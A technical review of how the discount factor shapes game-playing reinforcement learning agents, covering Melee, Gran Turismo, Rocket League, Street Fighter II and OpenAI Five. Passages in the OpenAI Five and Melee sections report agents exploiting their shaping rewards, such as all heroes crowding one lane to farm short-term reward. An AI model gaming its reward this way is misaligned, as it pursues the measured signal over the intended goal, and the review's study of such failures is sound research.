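Naik and colleagues argue that the discounted sum is not a proper objective for tasks without an end. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Suppose a network can represent only two policies. One is worth 10 from state X and 4 from state Y, and the other is worth 8 from X and 7 from Y. Each is worse than the other in one state, so neither is optimal. A table with a separate entry for each state could match the better policy in both states, but a network that uses the same weights for many states often can't.

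One way to rank the two policies is to average each one's values over the states, weighted by how often that policy visits them in the long run. If $\bar r(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward per step, every future step then has the same expected reward, and the weighted average is

$$\bar r(\pi)\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

When policies are ranked by their average discounted value, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it in the long run, the ranking depends only on average reward and not on the discount factor γ. Algorithms such as Q-learning instead choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state, so for them γ still affects which policy is best.

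The standard reply is to raise γ above the critical value past which the best discounted policy is also the best in the long run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), which itself favours average reward, accepts that this works particularly well when the best action is clearly better than the others. Naik and colleagues object that the critical value is hard to know beforehand and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. Wan and colleagues' results support the point about stability.

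The formal objection does not apply to a ten-minute match, because the total score is enough to rank any two policies. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this for episodic tasks, but add that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only" and have the same problems as endless ones.

A second reply treats γ as a setting of the learning algorithm and leaves the goal undiscounted. Petrik and Scherrer take this approach, as do Jiang and colleagues, who use one γ for planning and another for evaluation. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) is more critical of this practice, calling the discounted objective a "crutch" for long-term average performance. Naik and colleagues do not rule out discounting as part of an algorithm, but they think it should not be the first approach to try. On this view, a designer should choose γ as Jiang and colleagues suggest, by testing several values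 on held-out data and scoring the results with the γ of the real goal. In their experiments, no fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but this procedure came close to the best γ for each amount.

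## Agents trained to look a few seconds ahead

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 fighting game in which players score by knocking opponents out of bounds. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained agents with a discount half-life of two seconds, and one agent outscored ranked professionals. So a very short horizon didn't prevent strong play in this game. But because of how the researchers set up training, the agent can't serve as an example of caution on a last life.

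### A half-life of two seconds

The game runs at 60 frames a second and the agent acted on every other frame, so it made 30 decisions a second. The discount halves a reward's weight every two seconds, or 60 steps, so γ is 0.5^(1/60), or about 0.9885, and the mean horizon is 87 steps, or 2.9 seconds.

The agent gained 1 point for each knockout and lost 1 each time the opponent knocked it out. Knockouts alone were too rare to learn from easily, so Firoiu and colleagues added a small reward for damage dealt and a matching penalty for damage taken. Damage doesn't end a life in Melee, but it makes a fighter fly further when hit, so a later knockout is more likely. The damage term also offsets some of the discounting. If a hit early in a life leads to a knockout 20 seconds later, the lost point is discounted to about 0.001 at the time of the hit, while the damage penalty applies immediately.

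After two weeks of training against old copies of itself, the agent played people at two major tournaments. The published results cover ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The agent scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of them, 65 to 36 in total. Both sides played the same character, Captain Falcon, on a single stage. The agent reacted within 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for a person, so some of its success may have come from faster reactions.

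Another agent in the study, trained by Q-learning against the game's built-in opponent, learned to accept a small loss for a larger gain. It stood at the edge of the stage and took the first hit of a two-part attack. The second part then missed and carried the opponent over the edge, which earned the agent a full point. With a two-second half-life, the reward still outweighs the loss if it follows closely.

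One player beat the tournament agent by crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. A short horizon doesn't explain this well, because the agent loses a full point almost immediately when it falls. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the agent had never encountered such a strategy because it had trained only against copies of itself. They then trained six agents, each playing a different character, against one another, and these didn't behave the same way. Later agents that trained against the six found no comparable trick to beat them, so the researchers tentatively declared the weakness resolved.

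The agent never trained with a last life. Tournament games end after four knockouts, but Firoiu and colleagues set the game to infinite time and split play into episodes a few seconds long. After a knockout, the fighter reappeared in the middle of the stage. Every knockout carried the same one-point penalty and none ended the game, so discounting cannot have taught this agent to guard its last life in a tournament the way the agent in the lives model does.

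A milder version of the pattern could still occur within each life, where damage acts like a health bar. The published results include knockout counts but not how risk-taking varies with damage, so they don't show whether this happens.

The episode cuts may have shortened the horizon further. If an episode lasted five seconds and the program treated each cut as a termination, the effective γ would drop from 0.9885 to about 0.982 and the half-life from 2 seconds to 1.3, according to the approximation for unseen time limits. The paper doesn't specify how the updates handled the cuts.

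### What later Melee agents changed

The first change was slower reactions, and in the 2017 study performance fell sharply when actions took effect about 6 to 10 frames late. Firoiu and colleagues suspected that the delay made it harder to tell which actions had earned a reward. Discounting is an unlikely cause, because a delay of *d* steps multiplies the rewards that follow any action by the same $\gamma^d$, which doesn't change how the actions rank. Truncated returns may have contributed. The agents learned from ten steps of observed rewards plus a value estimate, so an action that took effect several steps late could influence only the last few of those rewards.

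In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) instead counted an action's rewards only from the moment it took effect. They also gave the agent a learned model that predicts the state the game will be in when its action takes effect. With a delay of about 200 milliseconds, an agent with this model won three of eight games against Professor Pro, ranked 41st in the world, while an agent without it lost all six of its games. The model predicts only far enough ahead to cancel the delay, so it doesn't lengthen the planning horizon. These games went to four knockouts, so they had a last life, but the study reports only wins and losses.

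Firoiu's next project, *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, which he presents under the username vladfi1, trains its agent to imitate recorded matches before starting self-play. He reports that this makes the agent play much more like a human. If the players in the recordings guard their last life, the agent can copy that habit whatever its γ. Late caution in such an agent would therefore be weak evidence of a short horizon.

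Imitation can also leave an agent with weaknesses that look short-sighted. The notes to *Behavior-cloned Super Smash Bros. Melee bots trained on human Slippi* list poor edge guarding (keeping a knocked-off opponent from returning) and poor recovery (getting back to the stage oneself). A steep discount cannot be the cause, because a network that only copies human moves doesn't maximise a discounted return.

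Other projects changed the agent's task or reward. In *Nintendo Super Smash Bros. Melee* (2017), a student project, the best agent learned to avoid the toughest built-in opponent for a full minute 74.6% of the time. Xiong and Xia compare five training methods under three reward schemes, one of which uses survival penalties. Such a task or reward can make an agent cautious from the start even if its horizon is short.

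### The nearest first-hand account

A short horizon may make an agent spend its reserves early and become careful only near defeat, but theory supports this full pattern better than any documented agent does. The closest first-hand account comes from a racing game and covers only the early haste.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that makes ten decisions a second and beat a team of four top players. It passes at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes so early that the opponent has room to use the slipstream (the reduced air resistance behind another car) to pass it back. It also tries hard to pass a car that is about to serve a penalty, where a human driver might wait for that car to slow down. Wurman and colleagues describe both habits as weaknesses in strategic decision-making.

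A short horizon could produce the first habit. GT Sophy's passing reward was symmetric, so it gained points for moving ahead of a nearby car and lost them if that car moved ahead again. Suppose a completed pass is worth *x*. The agent can pass now and lose the place *k* steps later, or wait *k* steps and pass for good. It passes early if

$$x-\gamma^k x > \gamma^k x$$

which means that $\gamma^k$ is below one half, or that the wait is longer than one half-life of the discount. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the limit would be 6.9 seconds. Without discounting, the early pass gains nothing, because the agent loses the points again.

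But GT Sophy's inputs and training could also explain its early passes. It could see only about six seconds of travel ahead on the track, whatever its γ. Its published inputs include the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars but not pending penalties, so it may have been unable to predict that waiting would make the pass easier. Its opponents may also have punished early passes too rarely. In separate tests, Wurman and colleagues found that an agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and that removing parts of the collision penalty also increased aggression.

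### Other causes of early recklessness

An agent whose shaping reward is too large can behave much like one with a short horizon. The *RLGym PPO Guide*, a developer's manual for training agents to play the car-football game Rocket League, distinguishes rewards given once for an event from rewards given on every step while something continues. It recommends much smaller weights for the second kind because they add up. In its example, a goal is worth 10 points, while moving the ball towards the opponent's goal is worth up to 0.1 points per step, at 15 steps a second.

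At γ = 0.99, a shaping reward of 0.1 on every step adds up to 10, as much as an immediate goal. This is an upper limit, because the ball can't fly towards the goal forever. At γ = 0.995, the limit doubles to 20, while a goal is still worth at most 10. If shaping rewards cause the recklessness, a longer horizon may therefore make it worse.

The guide also ends each episode when a player scores or when ten seconds pass without anyone touching the ball. With these settings, an agent can learn to avoid conceding a goal, but the penalty for conceding is the same whether the match is level or nearly lost. Like the Melee agent, it has no incentive to play more carefully near defeat.

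A crude attack can be the best strategy against a weak training opponent. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II against a scripted opponent. An agent that made a decision every 16 frames won all 100 test games against the character it had trained on. Against ten of eleven unfamiliar characters, it won at most one of 20 games per character. Nguyen and colleagues think that the scripted opponents are vulnerable to an agent repeating the same move, and that agents learn this tactic more easily when they make fewer decisions.

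Their experiment also shows how easily the planning horizon can be confounded with other settings. They kept γ at 0.94 while changing the number of frames between decisions, which also changed the discount half-life in seconds.

| Frames per decision | Half-life at γ = 0.94 | Games won against the training character |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 s | 74% |
| 8 | 1.5 s | 89% |
| 16 | 3.0 s | 100% |
| 60 | 11.2 s | 100% |

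Longer intervals between decisions made repetitive tactics easier to learn but also gave later rewards more weight, and the win rates alone can't show how much each effect mattered. A cleaner comparison would keep the discounting half-life at 1.5 seconds, with a γ of about 0.97 for 4 frames per decision and 0.63 for 60.

An agent may also waste a resource because it can't see how much is left, or because its value function doesn't reflect what the resource is worth. Sometimes spending early is the best play, as with spare lives that would otherwise be left over when time runs out.

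### Changing only the discount factor

The most direct test is to retrain the agent with a different γ and keep everything else the same, including the step length, rewards, opponents, inputs and amount of training. If discounting is responsible, doubling the half-life should double the longest wait that the agent accepts for a given larger reward. For the Melee agent, raising the half-life from two seconds to four means raising γ from 0.9885 to 0.9942.

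*Temporal Mini-Race Duration* describes a test on a racing agent whose training counts rewards only within a fixed stretch of driving. The developers compared stretches of 3.5, 7 and 14 seconds. The test changes a hard cutoff rather than a discount factor, but it still varies only how far ahead the agent's rewards reach.

If raising γ doesn't reduce reckless play, discounting may still be the cause. Training often becomes less stable as γ rises, so the new agent may be reckless because it learned badly. A tester needs several training runs at each γ and should check that each agent does well by its own discounted objective. Lowering γ is a useful second comparison, because learning is usually easier at lower values and a shorter horizon should make an agent give up its reserves more readily.

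### Comparing play in identical states

A tester can also save the game at one moment, make copies that differ only in the number of lives or shells left, and compare the agent's choices. Complete matches are harder to interpret because an agent on its last life is often cornered or under attack, and may retreat because of its position rather than its life count.

If the agent makes the same choices in every copy, it is not using the count. The count may be missing from the input, or the network may have learned to ignore it.

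Nguyen and colleagues made a looser comparison of this kind with an agent that chose its own interval between decisions. They thought it might react faster when low on hit points, but the intervals it chose had no apparent relation to its hit points. This is some evidence against late caution in this agent, although reaction speed is only an indirect measure of risk-taking.

If the agent takes more risks when it has more lives, the cause could be a short horizon or sensible use of spare lives. To find out which, the tester can play on from the same saved state many times, sometimes riskily and sometimes carefully, and score each run by its discounted reward, its undiscounted total reward and the result of the match. In the lives model with two lives left and γ = 0.99, risky play on the spare life has the higher discounted value, but safe play has the higher undiscounted total, by 1,000 points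 to 600. One would expect this reversal from a short horizon. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal between complete agents on their task with deadlines.

The table gives the choice that should score higher under each explanation, for an agent that has taken the risky option.

| Cause of the early risk | Discounted reward | Plain total of rewards | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | risky | careful | careful |
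| Shaping reward too large | risky | risky | careful |
| Risk is the best play | risky | risky | risky |
| Poor value function | careful | either | either |

If risky play scores worse even by the discounted measure, the likely cause is a poor value function, since the agent is then failing at its own objective. The tester can confirm this by comparing the value function's estimates with the discounted returns observed from each copy. The tester needs to check separately whether weak opponents are the cause, because risky play may score better by all three measures against the training opponents and worse against new ones.

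In the careful runs, the agent needs to keep playing carefully until it has lost the spare life. If the agent in the lives model plays safely for only one step and then returns to its usual policy, it soon wastes the spare life anyway. The safe step raises the expected total by only 0.8 points, while the score from the last life alone has a standard deviation of about 500.

### When caution begins

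The timing of the change is another clue. If an attack eventually leads to a loss ten times as large as its immediate reward, a discounting agent should stop attacking log₂ 10, or about 3.3, half-lives before the expected loss. The Melee agent's half-life is two seconds, so it should stop about 6.6 seconds before the expected loss, whether the match has lasted one minute or five.

Changing the opponent's strength can show whether the agent is responding to the time left before defeat or to its health. Suppose the agent has 100 health points and has trained against two opponents, one that takes off 5 points a second and another that takes off 10. If the agent becomes cautious 6.6 seconds before defeat, it should do so at 33 points against the weaker opponent and 66 against the stronger. An agent that has learned to retreat at a particular health level, perhaps because its reward includes a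 penalty for low health, should retreat at the same level against both.

The tester has to estimate the time to defeat from runs in which the agent keeps attacking, because retreating postpones the loss. The tester should also vary the match clock independently of health. If the best undiscounted play depends on the time left, an agent that plays well should change its behaviour with the clock even when its health and position are the same. A short-horizon agent should respond much less until the end of the match is within a few discount half-lives. If the agent becomes cautious much later than the discount implies, that suggests a poor value function, because the agent is giving the coming loss even less weight than γ does.

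## OpenAI Five: lengthening the horizon in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes collect gold, largely by killing small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base, and spend it on items that make them stronger. Towers protect the routes to each base, and the first team to destroy the main structure in the other's base wins. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five. Gold collected in the first few minutes can help decide a fight half an hour later. Early control of the map can also help decide it, because a team that holds more ground can collect more gold safely.

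*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It learned with PPO by playing against itself and, in one game out of five, against older versions of itself.

### From one minute to fourteen

OpenAI's June 2018 system began training with a mean horizon of 67 seconds and ended with one of 7.4 minutes. The run that produced the final version began at the end of that month with a mean horizon of 60 seconds and finished with 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. At 0.133 seconds a step, a 14-minute horizon corresponds to a γ of about 0.99984. Berner and colleagues adjusted such settings when progress levelled off. They lacked the resources to test each change in a separate run, and they do not claim that their values are the best.

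The table shows how much a win after 45 minutes counts at the start of the match. It includes a second agent, Rerun, which the team trained from scratch in 2019 with the finished software, and a small experiment that rewarded only the result of the match.

| Agent | γ | Mean horizon | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 system, at first | 0.998 | 67 s | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Rerun, at first | 0.9993 | 3 min | 0.0000003 |
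| Rerun, at the end | 0.9996 | 6 min | 0.0006 |
| June 2018 system, at the end | 0.9997 | 7.4 min | 0.002 |
| Final OpenAI Five | 0.99984 | 14 min | 0.04 |
| Result-only experiment | 0.99996 | 60 min | 0.47 |

The long horizon depended heavily on the value function. Generalised advantage estimation used λ = 0.95, so even at the final γ, the direct weight of an observed reward halved with every 1.8 seconds of delay. The training data also came in pieces of only 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

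### Resuming training with a longer horizon

To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a mean horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with several horizons, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes. One copy stayed at 180 seconds for comparison. They started from a skilled agent because they expected only agents that already played well to plan far ahead. They measured each copy's win rate against the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, with smaller gains towards the top of the range.

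The researchers conclude that training could connect actions with rewards 6 to 12 minutes later. The win rates don't fully establish this, because a longer mean horizon raises the weight of every delayed reward, even fairly near ones. A reward three minutes away is weighted by 0.37 at a mean horizon of 3 minutes and by 0.78 at 12 minutes, so the agents may have won more often by making better use of the next few minutes. The test also didn't measure how freely the agents spent gold or abilities, or how well a long horizon would have worked from the start of training.

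Berner and colleagues infer from Rerun that the last increase in the horizon, from 6 to 14 minutes, was ultimately not important. Rerun's mean horizon never exceeded 6 minutes, yet it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five after about a fifth as much computation. Rerun had the advantage of training on the finished version of the game throughout, so its success shows only that 6 minutes was enough for this level of play, not that it is better than 14.

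In Wan and colleagues' robot tasks, raising γ usually made agents worse. Scale may explain the difference from OpenAI Five, where each update averaged across one to three million steps, removing much of the noise that a long horizon adds. The Dota experiments did not vary batch size and horizon together, so they can't confirm this.

### Points for gold, kills and towers

An agent can work towards a win beyond its horizon if it is also rewarded for nearer events on the way there. In OpenAI Five's reward function, a win was worth 5 points to every hero on the team, and destroying an outer tower was worth 2.25. Heroes also earned a small amount for each unit of gold and experience, and a hero lost a point for dying. The program subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so each hero lost 5 points when the other team won.

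With the 60-second horizon at the start of training, a win 45 minutes away was worth almost nothing, but the reward for a tower that would fall in 30 seconds kept 61% of its value. Destroying towers also opens the way to the enemy base, so by taking them for their reward the agent made progress towards winning, even though the win itself hardly counted in its discounted return.

These intermediate rewards outweighed the result for much of the match. At the final horizon, the 10-point difference between winning and losing was worth 0.40 points at the start of a 45-minute match, less than a fifth of the reward for destroying an outer tower immediately.

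Berner and colleagues also multiplied every reward except the one for the result by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow so strong that, without this scaling, the agent would earn most of its reward late and neglect the early game. By the end of a 45-minute match, the scaling factor has fallen to 0.1 and the discount weight of the result has risen from 0.04 to 1. Compared with a tower taken at the same moment, the result therefore counts about 250 times as much at the end of the match as at the start. If the agent plays differently late in a match, the change could come from this scaling as well as from being close to defeat.

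Intermediate rewards need careful balancing. Killing a hero already brings gold and experience, so the designers gave the kill itself −0.6 points to lower the total reward. They also gave −0.16 points for a last hit, the blow that kills a soldier and collects its gold.

Even with this balancing, the agents found ways to earn points with poor strategy. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane (one of the three paths between the bases) and fought anyone who came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the gold in the other lanes. The developers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, although a later comparison suggested this may not have been necessary.

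The team also found an improvement by accident. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its learned parameters to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, but its intermediate rewards stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think this is why training had not produced the improvement.

OpenAI also tried rewarding only the result. In a one-against-one version of the game, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professionals, below OpenAI's best agent with intermediate rewards. In the full game, Berner and colleagues gave an agent rewarded only for the result a mean horizon of one hour. It consistently beat a program with hand-written rules but needed much more experience than an agent with intermediate rewards and a 3-minute horizon. They watched its games and judged that it played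 less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The weaker early play is plausible, since early moves are the hardest to connect with a distant result. But the experiment changed the rewards and the horizon together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Map control and two defeats

In June 2018, OpenAI presented the system's play as evidence that it was optimising over a long horizon. Its heroes grouped to attack towers when they could have been collecting gold, and they repeatedly gave up their own safer lane to control the opponent's. William Lee, a commentator and former professional known as Blitz, said he had learned the second tactic only after eight years of play.

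However, the reward function weakens this evidence. Destroying an outer tower gave every hero on the team as much reward as one hero would get for collecting 375 gold. Giving up gold to attack a tower may therefore not reduce reward, and an agent with a horizon of a minute or two could learn to do it. OpenAI also observed that the system gave its weaker supporting heroes gold early, so that the team's damage peaked sooner and it could win fast. Discounting similarly encourages a team that is likely to win to hurry, though a fast win can also be sound strategy.

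OpenAI Five beat a team of very strong players, four of them with professional experience, in early August 2018 (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both its matches at The International, the game's annual championship, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and the other to a team of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each match.

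Critics thought the bots lacked long-term strategy. TechRadar quoted the games researcher Mike Cook, who found them very good from moment to moment but bad at large-scale decisions. In the second match, one of the Chinese players gathered resources for a late advantage while his four teammates kept the bots busy, and the bots didn't seem to notice. *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, a 2018 article in The Verge, quotes Cook calling the players' strategy natural for people but "extreme long-term planning" for bots. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, concluded in the same article that long-term thinking needed new kinds of systems, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, disagreed.

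The article also reports OpenAI's figure for the system's planning horizon, a "reward half-life" of 14 minutes. Since 14 minutes is the final system's mean horizon, someone probably confused the two measures, in which case the half-life was 9.7 minutes. Either way, a win 20 minutes away kept at least about a quarter of its weight. With a mean horizon of 14 minutes, gold and kills 20 minutes away kept only about 9%, because their rewards were also scaled down as the game went on. The system therefore had some incentive to prepare for the late game, but much less than it would have had without discounting.

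Discounting may also have made it harder for OpenAI Five to recover from a bad position. The Verge reported that the bots struggled once their opponents had a sizeable lead, and that commentators suspected them of preferring safe, narrow wins to adventurous play. Discounting makes a later penalty count for less, so an agent that loses points for a defeat gains by delaying it. If only the rewards for winning and losing counted, OpenAI Five should prefer certain defeat in ten minutes to an immediate gamble with less than about a 25% chance of winning. No one tested whether this was why it failed to take risks.

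Some of the behaviour that looked short-sighted had other causes. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* reports that the bots lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster whose death brings a large reward. The developers had given Roshan random health in training so that it would sometimes be weak enough for the agents to kill. Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) explains that the agents then wasted time checking on it. The bots had also trained for only six days with a single vulnerable courier, the unit that carries items to heroes. Before that, each hero had an invulnerable courier that kept bringing healing items, which had led the bots to attack constantly. OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the losses and thought the system needed more training and bug fixes.

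The developers did suspect the intermediate rewards. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register (*Game over, machines*, 2018) that they lowered them overnight after the first defeat, hoping the bots would focus more on winning. The bots lost again the next day, but such a short trial shows little about whether the change was a good idea.

Brockman defended the system in an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. One bot had kept using its most powerful ability at the wrong time, and many people took this as proof that bots could never give up short-term gains for long-term ones. Brockman replied that a semi-professional had blamed an earlier bot's defeats on its strange habits, but a week later the bot was beating him with the same habits. He thought training would have removed the habits if they had mattered.

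That argument holds only for habits that noticeably reduce the reward the agent trains on. If a habit loses games but barely lowers the discounted reward, training will do little to remove it. The network that improved when someone set 128 of its numbers to zero shows that training could miss a real gain in win rate.

OpenAI (2019) reports that the April 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the version that played at The International, although they played on an updated version of the game that favoured the newer agent. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation. The developers had also enlarged the network and added new inputs and actions. If the 14-minute figure from August 2018 was the mean horizon, the horizon had already reached its final value when the bots lost, so lengthening it cannot explain the improvement. At least part of what critics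 took for an inability to plan was probably due to insufficient training.

### Buying heroes back early

When a hero dies in Dota 2, the player can wait for it to return or pay gold to revive it immediately, which is called a buyback. The player can't then spend that gold on items, and can't buy back again for some time. An early buyback therefore uses up resources that might be worth more later. OpenAI Five followed a hand-written rule for buybacks until December 2018, so only later games are evidence of the agent's own judgement.

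In April 2019 the bots beat OG, the reigning champions, in two straight games. The Register (2019) describes them as aggressive from the start of the first game, although the sides were about even for its first half. According to Player.One, immediate buybacks surprised onlookers and turned the game in the bots' favour. It quotes Brockman's message about earlier test games, "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". He added that it was hard to know whether the same would happen this time. Player.One also reports his view that the system generally favours short-term gains.

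The AI researcher Alex Irpan was unsure whether the buybacks made sense. He thought that early buybacks might have value, or that the bot might just be playing strangely and winning anyway. N0tail, one of OG's players, believed that his team could learn to beat the bots reliably over 50 games. He pointed to a weakness in how they dealt with vision (what each team can see of the map), not in how they spent gold. The bots' two wins can't settle whether the buybacks were sound, since a strong team can win despite a bad habit.

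The way OpenAI gave the network control of buybacks provides slightly better evidence. When the developers first did this, the network used buybacks worse than the hand-written rule had, and its overall play deteriorated. They then let it control buybacks in a gradually increasing share of training games, starting from zero and reducing the share whenever the agent's skill rating fell. This procedure would have caught buybacks that seriously damaged its play, but not ones that were only slightly too early.

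The reward function may also have encouraged early buybacks. The agent earned points when it gained gold and did not lose them when it spent the gold, so a buyback did not immediately reduce its score. Its only drawback was the loss of later rewards that better items would have brought, and an agent with a short horizon would give those rewards little weight. Comparing win rates from the same saved state, with and without a buyback, would show whether the buyback helped.

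Berner and colleagues report that the final agent generally used up items and abilities with long cooldowns (the time before an ability can be used again) more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. They warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the intermediate rewards probably influenced it.

For single-use items, part of the explanation may be that a script automatically bought replacements during the first part of the match. An agent that expects replacements has less reason to save what it holds. Abilities recharge on their own. If an ability has a two-minute cooldown and a better opportunity is more than two minutes away, the agent gains nothing by waiting, because it can use the ability now and have it ready again in time.

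If the better opportunity comes just before the two minutes are up, the agent has to choose between that opportunity and the earlier one. With the 60-second horizon used at the start of training, waiting has the higher discounted value only if the later opportunity is worth about eight times as much. With the final 14-minute horizon, the later opportunity only has to be worth 28% more. Both figures include the reduction of points with game time. Steep discounting could have made the agent waste abilities early in training, but discounting should have had only a small effect on the final version.

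The agent's development fits this calculation, though many other things also changed during training. Early on, it sought large group fights and neglected to build up resources. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later, it pressed its advantage when ahead but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. The final agent still attacked with heroes that were low on health, a situation in which people often play cautiously, and it seemed to judge precisely when the risk was worth taking.

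After the match with OG, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned many of these, but it won 99% of the rest. This record makes it unlikely that the system's free spending was a serious mistake against humans, even if they would have judged many individual decisions reckless.

Rerun made serious mistakes with the Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that enemies can then pick up. The agent's skill declined when it could buy the item. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made returns so variable that the value function became unreliable. A longer horizon might have made this worse, because it also adds variance.

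### Other ways to handle a long match

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was developed at about the same time and learned some of its long-range decisions from people. Berner and colleagues explain that its training used statistics from human games to guide choices such as the order of constructing buildings, while OpenAI Five relied on hand-written rules for comparable decisions such as buying items. Such guidance can let an agent follow a sensible long-term plan even if its rewards don't teach it one.

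During training, AlphaStar's value function also used information about the opponent that was hidden from the policy. Berner and colleagues note that this improved training and call it a promising direction for Dota. It could be particularly helpful with long horizons, which depend heavily on the value function.

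## Methods for making agents look further ahead

OpenAI lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon by using an amount of computation that few other groups have. Other researchers have tried to do it with less computation by changing the algorithm. Some of their methods make learning easier at a given γ, and others change what the agent maximises. In the lives model, an agent guards all three of its lives only if γ is above 0.9978, so a method that only speeds up learning at γ = 0.99 still produces an agent that wastes two of them, even if the method works perfectly.

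### Raising γ during training

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised γ while a deep Q-network was learning Atari games. After every 250,000 steps they applied the rule

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.98\,(1-\gamma_{\text{old}})$$

which lengthens the mean horizon by about 2% each time. γ reached the usual 0.99 after 20 million steps, so by this rule it started near 0.95, and the mean horizon grew from 1.3 seconds to 6.7. Errors build up less at a low γ, so the network can learn about the near future first and extend its estimates from there.

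François-Lavet and colleagues ran each game five times and compared the best scores after 20 million steps with those of a network that used γ = 0.99 throughout. The rising γ did better on average in four of five games. The average rose from 7,960 to 13,031 in Q*bert and from 4,072 to 6,095 in Seaquest, but the Seaquest gain came only from two runs that scored over 11,000. The other three Seaquest runs scored near 2,575, below every run with a constant γ. The researchers suggest that a low γ reduces exploration, so an agent can settle early on a mediocre way of playing.

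By 50 million steps, the rising γ alone was ahead in only three of six games. Scores improved in all six when the researchers also started with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) and lowered it over time. In Seaquest, the average score rose from 6,150 to 16,124. The researchers did not test the falling learning rate with a constant γ, so how much each change contributed is unclear.

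When γ rose past 0.99, scores in Q*bert and Seaquest fell sharply and the network greatly overestimated its future rewards. Raising γ on a schedule therefore helps an agent reach the usual horizon faster but does not extend it.

### Keeping estimates stable at a high γ

*Observe and Look Further* made γ = 0.999 workable on Atari by addressing this instability with a penalty, called the temporal consistency loss, on updates that change the estimated value of the next state. If no reward comes between two neighbouring states, the earlier one is worth 1% less than the later one at γ = 0.99 but only 0.1% less at 0.999. A neural network has trouble separating such similar values, so when it raises its estimate for one state, it tends to raise the estimate for the next state too. That second estimate sets the target for the first, so the target also rises, and the estimates can diverge.

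It also compresses the value estimates with the function

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01z$$

A return of 1 becomes 0.42, a return of 100 becomes 10, and a return of 10,000 becomes 199. The network can then learn from the raw game score without clipping it.

Because *h* preserves the order of returns, compression leaves the best policy unchanged in a game without chance. But when outcomes are random, the network averages the compressed numbers, which undervalues gambles. A 50% chance of 100 points gets the same estimate as a certain 32 points, so the agent would choose a certain 40 points over the gamble. This could make it look cautious for reasons unrelated to its horizon. For games with chance, the published guarantee that the estimates converge holds only for γ below about 0.02.

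The researchers trained the agent on 42 games with help from recordings of an expert player. It outscored an average human on 39 of them, and on 40 with a larger network, while the best earlier agent in the comparison did so on 32. They then removed one component at a time on six games. Without the consistency loss, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed. Removing the compression lowered scores a lot but left training stable, so it was the consistency loss that kept training stable at γ = 0.999. These tests didn't vary γ, so they don't show how much the longer horizon itself added to the scores.

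Because the expert's recordings continued after a lost life, the training episodes did too. Even so, according to the lives model, a discount factor of γ = 0.999 is high enough to make the agent protect several lives.

Van Seijen and colleagues tried instead to help agents learn better with low discount factors. They had traced the failures at low γ to action gaps that differ greatly in size between states. If the only reward is *n* steps away and a wrong step adds two steps to the journey, the right action is worth $\gamma^n$ and the wrong one $\gamma^{n+2}$. At γ = 0.8, the gap between them is 56,000 times smaller at 50 steps from the reward than at one step. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is 2 ln(1/γ), or 0.45, at any distance.

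Their algorithm therefore stores each value *x* as

$$f(x) = c\,\ln(x+\gamma^{K}) + d$$

where *c* and *d* only scale and shift the result. The term $\gamma^K$ keeps the logarithm finite when *x* is zero, and *K* is roughly the greatest distance, in steps, at which the agent can still distinguish good actions from bad ones. Setting *K* too high gives worthless actions large negative values and makes the gaps uneven again. Random outcomes also need care, because the average of several logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The algorithm therefore averages random outcomes on the ordinary scale before it converts them, and van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates then converge to the right values.

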